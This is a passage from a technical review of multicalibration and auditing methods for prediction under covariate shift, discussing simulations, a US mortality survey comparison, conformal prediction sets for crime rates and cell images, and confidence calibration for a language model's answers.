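Auditing with ridge regression removed between a quarter and a third of the bias in this table. Reweighting the two forests removed more, and it left a smaller average bias than ridge auditing in all 32 combinations of training size and nonzero shift. This counts against a strong reading of "competes with propensity scoring", since the theorem addresses bias in the target average. But the ridge-audited forests had lower squared error in 26 of the 32 combinations, and they required no target data.

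Reweighting also raised the causal forest's squared error in some cases, from 54 to 100 with 500 records and from 10 to 41 with 5,000.

The audits probably left so much bias because they stopped early. Kern and colleagues allowed at most five rounds, to avoid overfitting the small audit sample, and set the tolerance at 0.000001. Few runs can have met that tolerance in five rounds, so the predictors had improved but almost certainly not passed the audit, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them at that tolerance. Even with the five-round limit, the method wasn't always stable. With 2,000 training records and a shift of strength 1, the ridge-audited forests had an average squared error of 541, compared with about 14 for slightly weaker and slightly stronger shifts.

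In the second simulation the effect depended linearly on all ten covariates, and auditing helped less. With 5,000 records and the strongest shift, it reduced the two forests' bias only from 9.68 to 9.12.

Two further simulations used a small randomised trial and a large observational study in which an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. Kern and colleagues trained the forests on the observational data and audited them on the trial, whose participants had a different covariate distribution. They wanted accurate effect estimates for the observational population, so it was the target and the trial was the source for the audit.

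Here, tree audits reduced error more than ridge audits when the shift was strong. When the unrecorded factor affected outcomes in both datasets, the squared error with 5,000 training records and the strongest shift was 47.8 without an audit, 30.7 after a ridge audit and 14.8 after a tree audit. A causal forest trained on the observational data had an error of 17.7. Causal forests trained on the trial alone did best when there was no shift but very badly when it was strong, with their squared error rising from 7.7 to 117 at the smallest training size.

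### Why the best auditor differs

Ridge regression was the best auditor in the voting study and the first two treatment-effect simulations, while trees were best on Ye and Li's curved shifts and in the strongly shifted trials. The product bound reconciles these results because it implies that an auditor does well if it can approximate either the density ratio or the predictor's remaining errors.

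In the voting study, two of the three forms of shift were logistic, and the initial predictor was a forest. Forests tend to flatten trends near the edges of the data, and a linear correction can restore a trend that continues across the whole range. This explanation also fits the first treatment-effect simulation, where the shift was close to logistic and the effect was linear.

Ye and Li's targets depended on squares and products that also appeared in the outcome, so a linear auditor could describe neither the ratios nor the errors of a linear model. In Kern and colleagues' simulations with a trial, the unrecorded factor was present with probability 0.8 for people with above-average x₁ and 0.2 for the rest. It added 4 to the treatment effect, so the average effect jumped by 2.4 at the mean of x₁. A tree can match this jump with one split. A linear correction also continues its slope into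 regions where the trial has few participants, while a tree's correction levels off. Kern and colleagues don't test these explanations, but either would make ridge auditing worse as the shift grows, and the squared error of ridge auditing did rise.

Ye and Li recommend matching the audit class to the likely shifts and consider trees the safer default when little is known. The voting study makes that default look less safe, since tree auditing left considerable error under the simplest form of shift. MCBoost can evaluate several candidate corrections in each round, so an analyst could include both linear functions and trees. This would require more data, and none of these experiments tested it.

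The designs also favour auditing in general. Ye and Li shifted the two covariates that produced the curved part of the outcome, and Kern and colleagues' first simulation shifted the two that determined the effect. An initial predictor's errors then matter a great deal on the target, so an audit has much to correct. The benefit will be smaller if real shifts mostly involve covariates for which the predictor is already accurate.

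### Confidence intervals

In the ridge boosting simulations of Bruns-Smith and colleagues, which tested confidence intervals for an average slope, the covariates X₁ and X₂ had mean 0 in the source and mean −1, 0 or 1 in the target, and a third covariate depended on their difference. For a mean of μ, the density ratio is

w(x) = exp(μ(x₁ + x₂) − μ²)

For μ = 1 or −1, the mean square of w is e², or about 7.4. By the usual rule of thumb, 300 source records are equivalent to only about 40 target records. The boosted intervals still had good coverage with 300 source records. Intervals from ordinary kernel ridge regression had too little coverage even on the unshifted target, so boosting also corrected a problem that existed without the shift.

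Bruns-Smith and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times, so a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They report coverage but not bias or variance, so it is hard to tell how much of the ordinary intervals' failure came from being off-centre and how much from being too narrow.

### Prediction sets

Gibbs and colleagues tested their conformal method on simulated data with one covariate between 0 and 5. In one experiment, the groups were all the intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.5. The indicators of these 55 groups are all sums of the indicators of the ten half-unit intervals, so the fit has ten free weights. The randomised version of their method had the intended 90% coverage in the groups they displayed, while split conformal prediction had it only on average over the whole population.

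They then replaced the groups with five bell-shaped reweightings centred at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The second and fourth were narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Coverage matched the 90% target without a shift and under both narrow reweightings. All of these were in the class used for fitting, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test coverage outside that class.

The kernel version doesn't need a list of reweightings. Gibbs and colleagues ran it with the kernel exp(−12.5(x − y)²), whose bumps also have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a penalty of 0.005. Coverage under two bell-shaped reweightings closely matched the method's estimates, though it was not exactly 90%. This is an easy case for the estimates because the narrow reweightings from the previous experiment are single bumps of this kernel.

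Another experiment compared the conformal method with plain quantile regression, which leaves the new patient out of the fit. The covariates were independent and normally distributed, and each defined a group made up of the people for whom it was positive. Across 100 calibration samples, quantile regression often fell well short of 90% coverage, even at sample sizes that many analysts would consider large. The randomised version of the conformal method had 90% coverage on average at every sample size, and the unrandomised version had slightly more.

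The source of the shortfall is easiest to see in a group with its own threshold and 12 calibration records. Quantile regression at the 90% level sets the threshold at the 11th smallest score. A new patient's score falls below it with probability 11/13, or 84.6%. Including the new patient in the fit moves the threshold to the 12th smallest score and raises coverage to 12/13, or 92.3%. With 1,200 records, the difference almost disappears. When groups overlap, the shortfall also depends on the number of free weights, because each additional weight lets the threshold follow the noise in the calibration scores more closely.

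Ye and Li also audited a quantile predictor, using MCBoost with cross-validated stopping. Coverage in the groups moved closer to 90% and improved most in the smallest groups.

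## Tests on shifts found in real data

Real populations can differ in ways that nobody designed, and these may include concept shift, which the theorems assume is absent. To test an estimate on such populations, a researcher needs the target's outcomes but must not use them until the estimate is final. One study of US mortality meets these conditions well. Several of the other applications use real records but split a single dataset into source and target, or have no true answer to compare the estimate with.

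### Mortality in two US health surveys

Kim and Kern used two national surveys linked to death certificates. The source was the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults interviewed between 1988 and 1994. The target was the 1994 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738 records and survey weights. The outcome was death within 15 years, and the covariates were age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and body mass index.

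In NHANES, 27.67% of people died within 15 years, compared with 17.57% in NHIS. Much of this gap comes from age, since people aged 75 and over make up 13.69% of NHANES but only 6.75% of NHIS. Reweighting the six NHANES age groups to match their NHIS shares lowers the NHANES death rate to about 20.6%, which removes about 7 of the 10 percentage points.

The surveys also differ in ethnicity, with White people making up 43% of NHANES and 76% of NHIS. The density ratio runs from 0.32 to 2.57 across the four ethnic groups, a moderate shift. Weighting by ethnicity alone would give an effective sample size of 65% of the records.

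Kim and Kern estimated the overall rate and the rates of 12 groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The table gives errors in percentage points, with positive numbers for estimates that are too high. The last column gives the mean absolute error over the 12 groups.

| Estimate | Overall | Women | Age 18–24 | Age 75+ | Average size, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES rate, unadjusted | 10.10 | 8.63 | 1.57 | 4.22 | 6.50 |
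| Weighting, one propensity model | 2.37 | 2.40 | 0.00 | 3.53 | 2.02 |
| Weighting, one model per group | – | 3.99 | −0.39 | 2.85 | 1.66 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.43 | 6.03 | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| Hybrid: forest trained on weighted records | 0.35 | 1.89 | 5.18 | −0.25 | 2.10 |
| Forest after a ridge-regression audit | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.19 | 1.11 |

The plain forest removed 89% of the unadjusted overall error, without an audit or any target data during training. Post-processing removed another 6%, so someone who only wanted the national rate would have gained little from it.

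The hybrid has the smallest overall error, but mainly because its errors for men and women cancel. It is 1.34 points too low for men and 1.89 points too high for women. The audited forest is off by 0.11 points for men and 0.90 points for women.

Auditing helped more within groups, where it halved the average error and reduced the error in 11 of the 12 groups. The largest gain was among people aged 18 to 24, whose true death rate was 2.2%. The plain forest predicted 8.3% for them, and the audit lowered the prediction to 4.0%. For people aged 65 to 74, the plain forest's prediction was more than 3 percentage points too low. Both errors fit the tendency of forests to flatten trends.

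Weighting had a larger error than the audited forest in seven of the 12 groups, even when each group had its own propensity model.

### Where the audit made things worse

For people aged 75 and over, auditing raised the error from 0.51 to 2.19 points. Some of this increase could be chance. NHIS has roughly 1,300 people in this group, so even a perfect predictor would typically miss their observed death rate by 0.9 points.

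There may also be a small concept shift, with people who had the same recorded covariates dying less often in NHIS than in NHANES. NHANES began six years earlier, and US death rates were falling. Such a shift would make any method that reproduces the NHANES outcomes overestimate the death rate in NHIS. The two weighting methods estimated this group's death rate at 89% to 90%, and the true rate was 86.25%. The plain forest predicted 86.8%, but it may have been close by luck, with its own downward bias offsetting the concept shift until the audit removed that bias. Kim and Kern don't test this explanation.

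### What one pair of surveys can establish

Even a perfect predictor would have an overall error of about 0.2 points, because outcomes in the target vary randomly, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.52 is too small to rank the hybrid above the audited forest. The errors for women are more informative, because 2.43 points is about eight times the error that random variation would produce for that group.

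The 12 groups aren't independent tests, because each person belongs to three of them and all the estimates depend on the same two surveys. These surveys also suit the method unusually well, because they cover the same country at nearly the same time and record ten matching covariates, including smoking and health. The Boston hospitals described at the start look like a harder case.

The starting model also matters. Auditing corrected a random forest's errors at the youngest ages. An unpenalised linear regression on the same ten covariates would have passed a linear audit on its own training data without any correction. So the study is good evidence that auditing can fix a flexible model's group errors, but weaker evidence that every starting model needs a separate audit.

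### Applications without a clear true answer

Ye and Li applied their method for censored survival times to cardiovascular risk, using two large prospective cohort studies, and report that the results support it. Censoring makes such a test harder to interpret than the mortality study, because the benchmark is a survival rate estimated from incomplete follow-up in the target. If sicker participants leave both cohorts early, the prediction and the benchmark can agree because both are wrong in the same direction.

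Bruns-Smith and colleagues estimated the retirement-income profile from the 2018 American Community Survey, but there is no observed benchmark to compare it with. They note that the boosted profile is closer than the unboosted one to an economic model of pension and Social Security income. This is some support for the boosted profile, but it is not a test against outcomes.

Boosting also can't separate the effects of age and generation. People who were 89 in 2018 were born around 1929, and those who were 65 were born around 1953, so a difference in income between them could reflect their generation as much as their age. Bruns-Smith and colleagues call the example highly simplified.

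### Correcting an observational study with a trial

Kern and colleagues estimated the effect of hormone therapy on systolic blood pressure using data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied the therapy in both a large observational study and a randomised trial. The raw averages show why the observational data are hard to trust.

| Systolic blood pressure, treated minus untreated women | Observational study | Trial |
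|---|---|---|
| At baseline | −3.49 | −0.08 |
| At follow-up | −3.20 | +0.48 |

In the observational study, treated women had lower blood pressure at follow-up, but the gap was already there at baseline. Subtracting the baseline gap gives a rise of 0.29, close to the 0.48 in the trial.

Kern and colleagues trained their models on a random half of the 52,335 observational records. They audited the models on 250 to 1,500 of the trial's 14,531 participants and tested them on a separate half of the trial. They repeated the sampling 25 times for each audit size.

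When the models had only age and ethnicity as covariates, auditing the pair of outcome forests reduced the bias in the estimated average effect, even with small audit samples. With ridge regression as the auditor, the audited forests also had the smallest squared error for individual effects in most comparisons. This second result is less certain because nobody observes individual effects, so Kern and colleagues had to substitute estimates from other models fitted to the test half of the trial.

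When the covariates also included smoking, body mass index and baseline blood pressure, auditing brought little or no improvement. The table suggests that this is because baseline blood pressure accounts for most of the observational study's error, so a model that includes it has much less error left to correct.

Models trained on the trial alone gave unbiased estimates of average effects, but the estimates were noisy because the samples were small. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 17, the difference in means among 250 participants has a standard error of about 2, more than half of the 3.7-point discrepancy between the two studies. This noise makes also using the observational data attractive.

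This application doesn't test universal adaptability, because the audit used labelled records from the same trial population that supplied the test set. The application does show that a small trial can correct a large confounded study. This is useful, but it requires outcomes from the population of interest.

### Prediction sets for crime rates

Gibbs and colleagues tested their conformal method on 1,994 US communities, predicting the violent crime rate from population size, unemployment, income, racial composition and age structure. They assumed that an analyst cares most about coverage across racial compositions, so the unpenalised part of their class contained a constant and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. A penalised kernel part covered all the covariates.

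In each of 200 repetitions, 650 communities were randomly assigned to training, 650 to calibration and 694 to testing. Coverage met the 90% target both overall and when communities were weighted by each racial percentage. Split conformal prediction met the target only overall.

The tests also included groups that the theorem doesn't cover, such as communities above the 90th percentile for the share of Black residents. The function class contained that share as a linear function but not the indicator of being above a cut-off. Coverage was still better than with split conformal prediction for all four racial categories and all three cut-offs tried. A linear function of the share can already give these communities more weight, so it captures part of the shift toward them.

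For the other covariates, the method only estimates its coverage. The estimates showed too little coverage for older communities and too much for richer ones. At two points Gibbs and colleagues examined closely, the estimates agreed well with actual test coverage. Localised conformal prediction, which weights calibration records by their similarity to the new case, had similar coverage errors there but doesn't estimate them.

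Gibbs and colleagues combined their method with three base models and got the extra protection with sets about as wide as those from split conformal prediction. The exception was split conformal prediction around an ordinary linear regression, which gave wider sets.

The experiment used random splits of one dataset, so the distribution of outcomes given the covariates is the same in the calibration and test data. It therefore tests reweighting on real covariates and outcomes, but does not test whether covariate shift describes the difference between, say, two countries or two decades.

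### Prediction sets for cell images

The second dataset, RxRx1, contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. The images come from 51 experiments on four cell types, and small differences in laboratory conditions affect how the images look.

Gibbs and colleagues used a neural network trained on 37 of the experiments and randomly split the images from the other 14 into three sets. One set trained a second model to predict which experiment an image came from, one was used for calibration, and one for testing. The second model's predicted probabilities became the functions in the audit class. Unlike group indicators, these probabilities can be computed when a new image arrives without a label for its experiment.

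Coverage under split conformal prediction varied widely across experiments and cell types. With the learned functions, coverage was close to 90% for every experiment and cell type. Replacing these functions with the main directions of variation in the network's features gave nearly identical results, so the success doesn't depend on this particular choice of functions.

But every test image came from an experiment that had also supplied calibration images. An image from a fifteenth experiment would still get probabilities for only the 14 known experiments, and these might not capture how it differs from them. Holding out whole experiments would have been a stricter test.

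### Benchmarks with concept shift

Wu and colleagues tested their method on new environments and chose datasets where the relation between covariates and outcome probably changes too. The method audits with functions that may depend on the outcome.

- ACSIncome uses US census records to predict income. The environments are occupations with similar average incomes, and the test occupations are new.
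- PovertyMap uses satellite images to predict a poverty index. The environments are urban and rural areas, and the test images come from new countries.
- VesselPower predicts a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data. The test data come from different times and wind speeds, and the training data have no environment labels.

For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the one that did best on held-out source data. The "best rival" below is the best of the other methods designed for robustness. The last column gives results for a model trained on target data.

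| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Best rival | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, error | 0.487 ± 0.009 | 0.428 ± 0.009 | 0.455 ± 0.005 | 0.332 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.71 |
| VesselPower, error | 1.92 ± 0.23 | 1.61 ± 0.20 | 1.69 ± 0.18 | 1.18 |

(The errors are root-mean-square errors. The correlation is the lower of the urban and rural figures, so higher is better.)

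Only the income result is clear. The gain of 0.059 is more than four times its standard error and closes 38% of the gap to the model trained on target data. On VesselPower, the gain is about as large as its standard error, which was estimated from three runs. On PovertyMap, the gain is far smaller than the uncertainty.

On PovertyMap, ordinary training beat all nine robust prediction methods it was compared with. On ACSIncome, choosing its settings with target data would have lowered its error from 0.487 to 0.452, more than half the reduction achieved by multicalibration. Some of the apparent benefit of robust training may therefore come from avoiding a bad choice of settings.

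Multicalibration may make that choice easier. On VesselPower, models with low source error also had low target error when trained with Wu and colleagues' method, but not with ordinary training. This matters because an analyst usually has no target outcomes for choosing settings.

The results provide little evidence about the theorem for target averages, since these benchmarks measure the accuracy of individual predictions. They also don't show how much the outcome-dependent functions contribute, because the published results don't include a comparison with ordinary multicalibration.

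### Confidence scores for a language model

Covariate shift can also affect predictors that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. The covariates describe the question and the response, and their distribution changes when users start asking different kinds of questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) tests such predictors on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Some of the groups it uses are based on the question's topic, and others on the reasoning the model writes before its answer, such as whether that reasoning expresses uncertainty.

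One of their examples shows that a topic group can look well calibrated overall while groups of answers within it are not. Among 87 computer-security answers with predicted confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for the 34 answers where the model had considered several plausible options, and 90.6% for the other 53. If harder questions raised the share of these less accurate answers from 39% to 70%, overall accuracy would fall to about 62% while average confidence stayed near 76%.

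The next table gives mean squared errors on held-out questions from four benchmarks. "Ordinary calibration" replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores, without using groups.

| Benchmark | Initial scores | Ordinary calibration | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
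| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration alone achieved between 65% and 86% of the total improvement, so an analyst with badly calibrated scores should try it first and judge multicalibration by what it adds. Here, multicalibration using both kinds of group lowered the error by a further 18% to 26%.

Adding topics to the reasoning groups changed almost nothing on three benchmarks, but on PopQA, grouping by topic alone did better than grouping by reasoning alone. Calibrating on reasoning groups also reduced the calibration error within topics on all four benchmarks, compared with ordinary calibration, even though the procedure never used the topics.

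These figures come from questions of the same kind as the calibration data, so they measure the value of extra groups without a shift. Fedorova and colleagues also tested each predictor on the benchmarks that weren't used to calibrate it. They report that predictors with reasoning groups transferred well, and suggest that signs of hesitation may mean much the same thing across subjects. Still, each predictor did best on the benchmark used to calibrate it.
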